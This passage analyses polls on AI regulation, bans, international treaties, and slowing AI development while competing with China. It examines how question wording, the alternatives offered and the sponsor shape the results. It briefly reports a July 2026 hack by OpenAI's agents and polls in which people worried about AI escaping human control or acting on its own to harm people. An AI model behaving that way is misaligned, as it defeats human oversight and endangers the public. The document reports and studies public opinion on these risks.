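| Standards or no regulation | 73% to 7% (20% not sure) | 78% to 8% (14% not sure) |

In 2026, support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation. The toplines indicate that everyone answered both questions, so at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. Those answers are consistent for someone who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last.

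The change over time also depends on the pairing. Support for a ban rose 15 points in 17 months when the alternative was no regulation, but it barely changed when the alternative was standards, which gained 8 points. Fewer people were unsure in 2026, and people seem to have moved away from leaving AI unregulated rather than towards stopping it. Some of the change may come from differences between the polls, since the second surveyed only likely voters and asked about banning "more powerful" systems instead of "larger" ones.

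AIPI rightly reads the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, took a similar view of the 2024 results, telling TIME that voters did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted "some third way".

An advocate of a ban could still object that the standards option was unrealistically attractive. It required models to include guardrails against escaping human control, and nothing in the question suggested that engineers might not know how to build them. If they don't, respondents were choosing between a ban and standards that developers can't yet meet. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it, which is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards.

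AIPI also says its forced choices set each option "against its strongest objection", but in the toplines these three questions describe the options without giving any objections. Voters read nothing about how a ban might delay medicines or how anyone would enforce it.

AIPI ran the same experiment on a more familiar subject, data centres, and found a smaller effect. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents preferred no new data centres in their community. The share was 38% when the data centres came with guardrails on the AI. The guardrails covered AI safety and help for displaced workers but not noise, water or electricity bills, so they did not address many local objections.

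An earlier AIPI poll appears to confirm the preference for standards, but its results are hard to interpret. On 1–5 June 2024, AIPI offered voters four approaches, ranging from a pause to leaving companies free. AIPI reports in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* that 80% preferred safety mandates and 24% preferred self-regulation. These figures add up to 104%, so voters can't each have picked a single approach, even though AIPI writes that the question "forced voters to choose".

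### What this means for polls on a ban treaty

A poll that asks only whether people support a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI leaves them to imagine the alternative. Some will compare the treaty with having no controls on AI, and others with a treaty that sets safety standards. The 49% who supported a ban in AIPI's poll and the 60% in ControlAI's British poll could each include many people who would choose safety standards instead if a pollster offered them.

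The 42-point fall does not apply directly to a treaty. AIPI's ban applied to American companies and the question did not mention other countries, so a voter might have rejected it because China would keep building. That voter might support a treaty that also stopped China. The treaty questions also covered only smarter-than-human AI, while AIPI's temporary ban would stop anything more powerful than today's models. Both differences suggest that a ban treaty would do better against a standards treaty than 21% to 66%, but no pollster appears to have asked, so how much better is a guess.

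The pairing with standards is also not always the fairer test. If the real alternative to a treaty is no agreement between countries, the 63% may be a better guide than the 21%. American rules in late 2026 fall somewhere between AIPI's options, since the government tests some advanced models but companies take part voluntarily.

### Treaties, the UN and China in AIPI's other polls

AIPI appears not to have asked about an AI treaty again after 2023, and most of its other international questions are narrower. In July 2023, for example, 60% supported international rules for military AI and 17% opposed them. AIPI's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reports that 48% of 1,222 people polled on 13 December 2023 thought the European Union should pass its AI Act, while 13% thought it should not, and that 64% wanted similar testing requirements in the United States. This is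 little evidence of support for a treaty, because a country can copy a foreign law without making any commitment to other countries.

The January 2025 bill that would promote international collaboration on AI standards, among other things, drew 47% support and 16% opposition. Support was 9 points lower than for simply putting the US AI Safety Institute into law, though the bill's other provisions may explain the difference.

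None of the questionnaires from May 2024, January 2025 and June 2026 has a question about a UN body or an agreement with China. Their policy questions about China concern keeping technology from it. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that 73% would restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. The share was 61% in its *AIPI Survey*, a poll of 3 May that appears to date from 2024. Support for stopping exports of powerful AI to adversaries has barely changed. It was 64% in that poll, 63% in both June 2024 and January 2025, and 64% in June 2026, when the question covered somewhat broader controls.

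These majorities don't show that voters would refuse a deal with China. During the Cold War the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it, and a voter could want both for AI.

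## American and British polls on slowing down while China competes

Several pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development in September 2026, when warnings about AI escaping human control were in the news. Most respondents wanted development to slow down, but Americans were more divided if slowing down meant falling behind other countries. A British poll in 2024 found a similar division. None of these pollsters appears to have asked whether the United States and China should slow down together.

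### Slowing alone and slowing together

If the United States made its AI companies slow down and China did not, Chinese companies could catch up or pull further ahead. Americans would get some protection from dangerous American models but none from Chinese ones. An agreement that both countries kept would slow both, so neither would gain on the other. A poll about a national slowdown therefore does not measure support for a treaty, because someone can oppose the first and support the second.

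A simple model shows how the two opinions are related. Suppose a voter gives a score to each of three outcomes: R if both countries race, A if America slows down alone, and B if both slow down. To decide about slowing alone, the voter only has to compare A with R. A treaty is a gamble, because China might cheat. If p is the voter's estimate of the chance that it does, the voter should prefer the treaty to a race when

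(1 − p) × B + p × A > R

A hypothetical voter might score a race at 0, a joint slowdown at 10 and slowing alone at −5. This voter opposes slowing alone but should accept a treaty if the chance that China cheats, leaving the United States to slow alone, is below two-thirds. A voter who dreads falling behind and scores slowing alone at −40 should accept the treaty only if that chance is below one-fifth. The America's New Majority Project poll found that most Americans don't trust China to keep an AI agreement, so many voters who dread falling behind would probably reject a treaty too. Inspections could win some of them over, because the United States could speed up again once it caught China cheating.

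Voters who would slow down even if China did not should accept the treaty whether or not they trust China, provided they prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Support for slowing alone would then be a minimum estimate of support for slowing together. In practice, though, someone who wants slower development to protect jobs may still object to foreign inspectors or to a commitment that is hard to leave. And people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not have thought about China at all.

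### The American polls of September 2026

The polls followed several months of alarm that began with the hack by OpenAI's agents in July. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging America's top AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. The proposal works like a treaty between companies, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

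Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). On whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico described these groups, 63% in total, as seeing a real possibility.

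The poll also had people choose between two positions. One was that AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks. The other was that developers should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

| Politico Poll, September 2026 | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
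| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Harris and Trump voters differed more on policy than on the risk. The gap on risk was 10 points, but the pause led by 30 points among Harris voters and by only 4 among Trump voters. At least 16% of Trump voters must have seen a moderate or greater risk of destruction without choosing a pause. Some may have thought that a pause would not work, that the benefits were worth the risk, or that China would carry on developing AI.

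The pause answer also combined two opinions, so people who wanted a pause but thought current AI was far from good enough had no answer that matched their view.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with the Politico result, because the reported answers to Politico's question were to pause or to continue, with no option to slow down. People who wanted a slowdown may have chosen the answer closest to their view.

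Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports that explanation. The poll offered adults four views of what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety drew 30%, and slowing down drew 47%, so 77% wanted one or the other. Support for stopping was 18 points lower than support for Politico's pause, though the wording also differed.

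The same poll, released on 30 September, found even more support for safety standards. It found that 86% of adults surveyed supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This question is better than one that mentions no drawback, but people who already want slower development may not see it as much of a drawback. A harder question would have asked about standards that let another country take the lead. Quinnipiac's pollsters clearly had the rivalry in mind, because they described the debate in their announcement as one of safety against economic advantage while the United States and China race.

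The fourth large poll, and the best documented, was conducted by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About a quarter of all adults polled thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

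AP-NORC used a probability panel and reported a margin of error of 2.9 points. Politico reported a lower margin, 2.2 points, from a slightly smaller sample because it added nothing for weighting. Its figure is what the formula for a random sample gives for 2,064 people. AP-NORC's figure is equivalent to a random sample of about 1,140, so it evidently accounts for the precision lost through weighting and sample design.

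Two smaller polls of registered voters came out at about the same time. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey described superintelligent AI as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, such as research, strategy and persuasion. If companies built it, 61% expected people to keep little or no control.

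The other poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress in New York. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast, but that AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Broad support for a slowdown may therefore have little effect on how people vote. A president could then ignore that support, or negotiate with China, with little political risk at home.

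None of these polls measured support for an agreement with other countries. Quinnipiac's questions on pace and guardrails were about companies in the United States, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. AP-NORC's question was also about AI in the United States. Respondents were therefore saying what America should do, and may or may not have assumed that other countries would do the same.

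### When the question mentions falling behind

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to the Politico Poll were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk to humanity. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China. In the same poll, respondents preferred pausing to continuing by 17 points when the argument for continuing was the benefits of advanced AI. The difference suggests that competition is a stronger objection to slowing down than lost benefits are, though a pause and a slowdown are different policies.

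Other polls that mention China have found much larger majorities for caution, partly because of how they describe the choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which about eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks to the United States. About two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not mention falling behind, so people could choose it and still hope that America would win.

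Change Research, a polling company that works mostly for progressive clients, stated the tradeoff more openly in April 2026. When voters had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if the country might lose its lead (Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026)). Politico's respondents were more evenly split five months later, and it is hard to know why. "Stricter rules" may sound milder than slowing down, and Politico surveyed all adults rather than voters. The China argument was also prominent in September, when Trump was using it against people who wanted a slowdown, and this may have affected the answers.

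AP-NORC asked people to rate priorities separately rather than choose between them. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly. Because someone could rate both as very important, the ratings don't show how many people would give up a lead over China to keep AI under control.

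Asking about losing a lead also presumes that America has one, but few Americans think it does. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults from its probability panel from 22 to 28 June 2026. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two countries were equally advanced, and 33% were not sure. On the day Pew released the results, Trump declared that "We're leading China", according to *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026).

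People who think China is already ahead might conclude that America needs to hurry to catch up, or that it has more to gain from an agreement, which would restrain the country in front. The polls don't show that the first reaction always prevails. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead in Pew's poll (43% against 30%), but Harris voters were keener than Trump voters on a pause in Politico's. Party loyalties could explain this, since Democrats may be both gloomier about the country under Trump and more worried about AI companies.

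Two earlier surveys show the same weakness in polls about competition. In its 2024 question about stopping any country from building powerful AI, the AI Policy Institute assumed that America had an advantage to use. In RAND's 2025 survey, people who worried more about China leading were more likely to choose the US government to run advanced AI, but RAND did not ask whether they would accept limits that also applied to China.

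### The Sanders–Casar bill

One poll from early September covered a bill with an international element, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, according to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

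Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and 68% supported it. The progressive news site Common Dreams says they supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and does not connect the 68% with the international agreements. The 68% is not an estimate of support for a treaty, whether or not the question mentioned those agreements. If it left them out, the result measures support for an American ban that might leave China free to continue. If it included them, some respondents may have supported the whole package only because the government would also try to bind other countries.

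Under the bill, the pause would end when an American regulator was ready, whether or not other countries had agreed to anything. A treaty could take effect only once China had joined. That condition might attract voters who fear falling behind but frustrate those who want action now.

Voters may also have pictured a more distant technology than the one the bill would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The word usually means a system far better than people at nearly everything, but a system could meet the bill's definition without being that capable. A lawyer could argue that some existing models already qualify. People who support banning superintelligence might hesitate if they learned that the ban could cover an assistant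 they use at work.

The poll's sponsor is politically close to Sanders and Casar, which may have affected the result. But 68% support is not surprising, given that 63% preferred a temporary ban to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Most of that 63% did not choose the ban over safety standards. A voter who wanted standards could easily have supported the Sanders–Casar bill because it seemed better than no regulation.

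### Britain and the technological frontier

British adults were almost evenly divided when Public First, the company that later ran the Politico Poll, gave them a similar choice in 2024, before Rishi Sunak called the general election in May. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report in *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024* that 39% wanted Britain to stay at the technological frontier, developing AI rapidly so that it has the world's most powerful systems. Another 43% preferred responsible development, even if that meant moving more slowly and "letting other countries like China take the lead". The other 18% chose neither.

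The 4-point lead for responsible development is close to a tie. If the poll had 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the two answers would be about 4 points before weighting. Public First also showed people arguments for each side, and they agreed with both sides' arguments almost equally. Opinion was divided within demographic groups and political parties, whereas in the American polls it divides largely by presidential vote.

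The wording probably pushed people in both directions, since few would choose to develop AI irresponsibly or like the idea of "letting" China win. The choice was also less realistic for Britain than it would be for the United States. Britain did not have the world's most powerful AI systems in 2024, and slowing down its companies would have made little difference to whether America or China led. Some respondents may have been expressing an attitude to British ambition or to China more than a view on AI policy.

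In the same survey, 68% supported creating an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security. Respondents could reply that a policy was unnecessary for now but might be needed later, so the 68% includes only people who wanted the organisation immediately. Regular global conferences of governments and technology companies to monitor progress had 61% support. By contrast, 17% wanted to ban new AI research immediately, and 40% thought a ban was a bad idea.

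Support for the monitoring organisation was 25 points higher than support for developing AI responsibly while China took the lead. This gap would make sense if many people want countries to control AI together but don't want Britain to hold back alone. The gap doesn't prove this, because people could approve of the organisation without giving anything up, while the other question forced them to choose. An organisation that monitors AI also might not slow anyone down. Public First could have tested the explanation by adding a third option to the forced choice, in which Britain and China both slow down under an agreement.

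British polls since then, such as ControlAI's in January 2025, have mostly measured support for controls without a rival in the question.

### Polling around the Trump–Xi meetings

No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether the United States and China should agree to limit or slow down AI, although the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping gave pollsters an obvious reason to ask. Trump travelled to Beijing in May, and in July he said that AI would be on the agenda for Xi's visit to the United States in September. The polls around the meetings were mainly about trade.

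Polling by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos before the Beijing summit found that Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance. Americans still wanted a strong trading relationship with China and lower tariffs to keep prices down (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*).

When American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, surveyed Americans about relations with China, 66% wanted Trump to "try to get a deal that will increase economic cooperation between our countries", while 12% wanted him to "take a hard line that will further separate our two economies". American Compass classed 39% of Americans as "China hawks", meaning that they see China as a rival or adversary and oppose letting it invest in the United States or buy American chips. Even they preferred the deal, by 55% to 24%.

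This is useful evidence that people can distrust China and still want to negotiate with it. But a trade deal has benefits that shoppers would notice, and tariffs are public, so each side can easily check that the other is complying. A limit on AI would be harder to check because it would depend on what happens inside data centres. American Compass's respondents were also unwilling to sell China the most advanced chips. Even younger adults, who were more open to selling it less advanced ones, overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Respondents might reject an AI agreement because they don't want to cooperate with China on sensitive technology, or support one because it would limit what China does with the chips it already has.

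The large independent pollsters have asked about related topics but not about support for an agreement. Pew Research Center's June survey covered the importance of American leadership in AI, which country is ahead, and whether AI will increase inequality between countries. Pew also found that men were more likely than women to think America was ahead (18% against 7%), though both more often named China.

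Fox News came closest with its May poll, in which voters split almost evenly between coordination and independence. The fieldwork began three days after Trump left for Beijing, but the question was about "other countries" in general. Respondents who chose coordination could have been thinking of Britain or Japan, and those who chose independence might still have accepted a deal that also slowed down China.

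## Where the surveys agree and what sponsors and wording change

Supporters outnumber opponents on almost every international AI measure pollsters have asked about, whoever paid for the poll. The margin varies widely, and support for a ban varies most. The sponsors range from campaign groups that want AI slowed or stopped to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation and worked with Public First on its 2024 surveys.

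All figures in the table are percentages. Where people had to choose between two policies, the "against" column shows the share who chose the other one.

| Date | Country | Sponsor and type | Pollster | Measure | For | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | US | Morning Consult (polling company) | Morning Consult | International regulations on AI | 67 | – | – |
| July 2023 | US | AI Policy Institute (advocacy think tank) | YouGov | International rather than national regulation | 41 | 24 | 35 |
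| July 2023 | US | AI Policy Institute | YouGov | International rules for military AI | 60 | 17 | 23 |
| August 2023 | US | AI Literacy Lab (university) | – | Stop AI development until a global ethical framework exists | 57 | – | – |
| September 2023 | Britain | Ipsos (polling company) | Ipsos | Governments do too little together to regulate AI (against: too much) | 64 | 3 | 33 |
| 2023 | US | AI Policy Institute | Probably YouGov | Treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | 49 | 20 | 31 |
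| 2023 | US | Sentience Institute (research group) | – | Global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 70 | – | – |
| October 2023 | Britain | ControlAI (campaign group) | YouGov | Global watchdog | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| October 2023 | Britain | ControlAI | YouGov | Treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | 60 | – | – |
| February 2024 | US | Program for Public Consultation (university) | Own survey | Treaty with an inspection agency | 77 | About 22 | Under 1 |
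| February 2024 | US | Program for Public Consultation | Own survey | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81 | – | – |
| May 2024 | US | Center for Data Innovation (pro-innovation think tank) | Public First | Intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety, now | 59 | – | – |
| May 2024 | US | Center for Data Innovation | Public First | Regular global conferences, now | 54 | – | – |
| Spring 2024 | Britain | Center for Data Innovation | Public First | Intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety, now | 68 | – | – |
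| Spring 2024 | Britain | Center for Data Innovation | Public First | Regular global conferences, now | 61 | – | – |
| June 2024 | US | AI Policy Institute | Own survey | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI | 50 | 23 | 27 |
| January 2025 | US | AI Policy Institute | Own survey | Bill that includes international work on standards | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| April–May 2025 | US | Gallup and a competitiveness think tank | Gallup | Develop AI with other countries | 61 | 14 | 25 |
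| July–August 2025 | US | Program for Public Consultation | Own survey | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 74 | – | – |
| January–February 2026 | US | Fathom (AI policy nonprofit) | Forbes Tate Partners | International coordination rather than full US control | 49 | 41 | 10 |
| May 2026 | US | Fox News (media) | Fox News | Coordinate on regulation rather than act alone | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| June 2026 | US | AI Policy Institute | Own survey | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55 | 26 | 19 |

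RAND's question about who should run advanced AI doesn't fit these columns. Voice of the People described the majorities on its July 2026 treaty question only as "large".

When people judged a single proposal, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one wherever both figures are known. The lead was smaller when they had to choose between international and national control: 17 points in July 2023, 8 in early 2026 and 2 in May 2026, which is practically a tie. Three sponsors asked three different questions, so the shrinking lead may not mean that support declined.

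### A sponsor that is wary of regulation

The Center for Data Innovation's figures are the best evidence that campaign groups did not create these majorities. The center's director, Daniel Castro, wrote in the foreword to the American survey that the country must "stay on the frontier of AI development" and that the media regularly vilify AI companies. Even so, *What does the public think about AI? US, 2024*, by Dupont, Ali and colleagues, found that 59% of Americans wanted an intergovernmental safety body immediately.

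The British survey by Dupont and colleagues found a similar wariness of superintelligence, with 51% of adults thinking that trying to create one was a bad idea and 21% a good idea.

These two surveys also allow a cleaner comparison of the countries than the treaty questions of 2023 did, because the sponsor, pollster and proposals were the same. Murphy (2024), in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*, describes Public First polls of about 1,000 adults in each country that May. Support for the safety body was 9 points higher in Britain, with a margin of error on the gap of about 4 points before weighting. Support for labelling AI-generated content was also 10 points higher in Britain (76% against 66%), and labelling involves no other country, so the gap between the two countries on the treaty may have had little to do with treaties.

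Support for a ban varies much more. In the same surveys, only 22% of Americans and 17% of British adults wanted to ban new AI research immediately. But in February 2026, 69% of likely American voters agreed that countries or companies should not develop superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). Much of the difference comes from what the ban covers and when it ends.

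### Five ways to influence a result

A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the topics, wording, question order and alternatives offered, and by deciding which figures to publicise.

Polls only measure opinion on the topics their sponsors choose. One of the 25 AI questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll was about working with other countries. ControlAI asked about a watchdog and a treaty in 2023, but its summary of its January 2025 poll lists no international measure. No sponsor appears to have asked about joint testing, perhaps because few have much to gain from the question.

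Wording can change the result even when the sponsor and pollster stay the same. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists three results from the AI Policy Institute's 2023 polls with YouGov. 82% thought "we should go slowly and deliberately", 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". A campaigner could accurately quote any of the three as support for slowing down, but hardly anyone is against being deliberate, whereas stopping would mean giving something up.

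Question order may have affected answers to the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll. Its 1,004 respondents read six pairs of opposing statements before they reached the item on prohibiting superintelligence. In one pair, 77% chose the statement that AI must stay under human control and have a dependable off-switch, while 11% chose the one that began "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter". Few opponents of a ban would put their own case that way, and the item on superintelligence then appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". Agreement still varied between items, as 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, 14 points more than supported the prohibition.

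Two American polls on the pace of AI give the clearest example of how the answers offered affect the results. Public First offered three answers in 2023: 33% wanted to slow development, 39% wanted to keep the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. The AI Policy Institute's poll that July reported a choice between slower and faster, which split 72% to 12%. The share who wanted to go faster was almost the same in both polls. Public First's "slow" and "same pace" answers add up to 72%, which suggests that many people content with the current pace chose "slower" when they had no middle option. This is an inference, because the polls were a few months apart.

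Finally, sponsors choose which results to highlight for journalists. *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (Castro, 2024) listed popular domestic policies, including a ban on AI-generated content in political campaigns (57% support), but the press release left out the safety body (59%). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which disagrees with Castro about regulation, gave its own international result only a little more attention. Its report puts the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" on the cover and mentions shared standards in one sentence and one line of a chart. ControlAI, by contrast, put the 78% who support a watchdog in its opening paragraph.

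News coverage can follow the sponsor's choice. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* led its report of the June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll with a preference for caution over racing China. But caution won by only 50% to 23% on the question that described a plan to outpace China.

### Questions from sponsors worried about China

No AI company appears to have published a poll on international AI rules. The nearest equivalents from the other side of the debate are polls by the Center for Data Innovation and America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. Both asked Americans to weigh caution against competition with China in May 2024, a month before the AI Policy Institute did.

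| Sponsor | More cautious answer | More competitive answer | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% | 27% |
| Center for Data Innovation | Develop responsibly, even if China takes the lead: 35% | Stay at the technological frontier: 43% | 22% |
| America's New Majority Project | Rapid development in America is the greater risk: 36% | China becoming the world leader is the greater risk: 43% | 22% |

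The more cautious answer won in the poll from the sponsor that wants caution and lost in the other two. Each sponsor's wording favored its own side. In the AI Policy Institute's version, caution would not set America back in its rivalry with China, because the United States would use its lead to stop everyone else. The other two questions tied caution to a Chinese lead. America's New Majority Project opened its question by warning that slowing down "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader", then asked which was the greater risk "to the safety of the American people".

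Despite that opening, fewer than half of voters chose the Chinese threat. Among Generation Z, 53% thought rapid American development was the greater risk, compared with 31% of baby boomers and older voters.

The two China-focused sponsors' results show that majorities for caution can disappear when a question presents falling behind as a consequence of caution. Neither sponsor asked about an agreement that would also bind China.

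### Why comparing polls does not isolate the sponsor

To measure a sponsor effect, everything except the sponsor's choices would have to stay the same, and it almost never does.

Two British polls asked about testing by a government institute. One conducted for the government in 2023 found 62% support, and one for the campaign group ControlAI in 2025 found 82%. The gap can't be attributed to ControlAI's sponsorship alone, because the wording and the pollster also changed, and by 2025 the institute was no longer just an idea. The government also had its own reasons to want a good result.

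Advocacy groups' polls sometimes find less support than other polls. Quinnipiac University, which does not campaign on AI, found 86% support for independent safety standards, while 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

In 2025, 64% of Americans wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, while in 2026, 21% chose a ban over safety standards. The 64% figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October. The institute already favoured a pause, having organised the 2023 open letter that called for one of six months. Its survey briefly described expert-level and superhuman AI to respondents and asked about both benefits and risks.

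The institute's pause and the AI Policy Institute's ban would both last until AI is proven safe. The ban drew 63%, almost the same share as the pause, when the alternative was no regulation instead of standards. In the 2025 survey, 73% also supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both an immediate pause and regulated development, although a forced choice would have made them give one up. The difference between 64% and 21% therefore reflects the alternatives offered more than the sponsors.

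The 2025 survey also asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, but national government agencies were a very close second, so this result is weak evidence that Americans prefer international control.

### How to test a sponsor's wording

In a better test, a pollster would ask several sponsors each to write a question about the same proposal, such as a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. Each respondent in a single sample would then get one version at random, with the same answer options and on the same days. Any difference larger than the margin of error would probably come from the wording. The pollster could also randomise the order of questions and the alternatives. Topics and headlines would need separate study, because sponsors choose topics before the interview and headlines after it.

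The test needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two versions, each version needs about

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

respondents, where *p* is the typical level of support. With support near 60%, a 10-point difference needs about 380 people per version, and a 4-point difference needs about 2,350. Weighting increases both numbers.

YouGov ran a small test of this kind in April 2023. On 3 April it had told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, which cited "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% did while 13% did not (YouGov, 2023). Critics pointed out that the question gave only one side's view. So from 7 to 11 April YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question, chosen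 at random and including the original.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also re-ran the question that month with changes meant to reduce the pressure to agree. Its version referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and added the opposing view of other technology leaders.

| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its warning | 69% | 13% |
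| YouGov, second poll | No background | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The test supports that conclusion for large effects, but with about 330 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences of around 11 points or more, so a sponsor could gain 5 points from its wording without the test detecting it.

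More strikingly, support for the original question fell 8 points in about a week, from 69% to 61%, with no change in its wording. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce and twice the largest difference between the three versions. By the second poll, the letter was no longer fresh news, and that poll covered citizens rather than all adults and asked different questions beforehand. If rival sponsors had published the two results, many readers would have attributed the gap to bias.

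Some answers changed between the two polls, but concern about extinction did not. In both, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, even though the second poll asked about extinction before the question about the pause instead of after it, and listed AI among nine possible causes. For that question at least, a gloomy introduction seems to have mattered less than critics feared.

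Rethink Priorities suggests that it may have found lower support because its wording was more neutral. YouGov's randomized test casts some doubt on this, since adding the critics' view lowered support by only 1 point. But YouGov set unnamed critics against technology leaders, while Rethink Priorities gave both sides equal standing, so its opposing case may have been more persuasive.

Differences in sampling and answer options could matter just as much. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 usable respondents through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. It also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, while another 4% did not know. Its sample was not simply more hostile to controls on AI, since it found 70% support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration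 regulates medicines, compared with 55% in a January Monmouth University poll with very similar wording.

The replication is therefore good evidence that more Americans supported a pause than opposed one, by about two to one even with a counterargument. It can't show how much the wording affected the results.

### How sponsors answer the charge of bias

AI Impacts warns that the AI Policy Institute is an advocacy organisation, and that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities "may have agendas too". Some of the sponsors have not responded, and the rest have responded in different ways.

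The AI Policy Institute makes the fullest defence of its questions. It describes the June 2026 set as balanced, with "no advocacy-push items", and publishes the complete wording. Publishing the wording is the strongest part of the defence because it lets readers check whether the questions are balanced. Some do not fit that description. One asked voters to agree or disagree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. It gave no opposing view, and voters who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress acting had no accurate answer.

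The institute also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and that it used split samples, in which different respondents see different versions of a question. But the eight questions cover several policies, from voluntary testing to mandatory standards. The published results mark some questions as asked of only part of the sample, but none of these eight. The range therefore shows that many kinds of oversight are popular, but it can't be used to measure how much framing matters.

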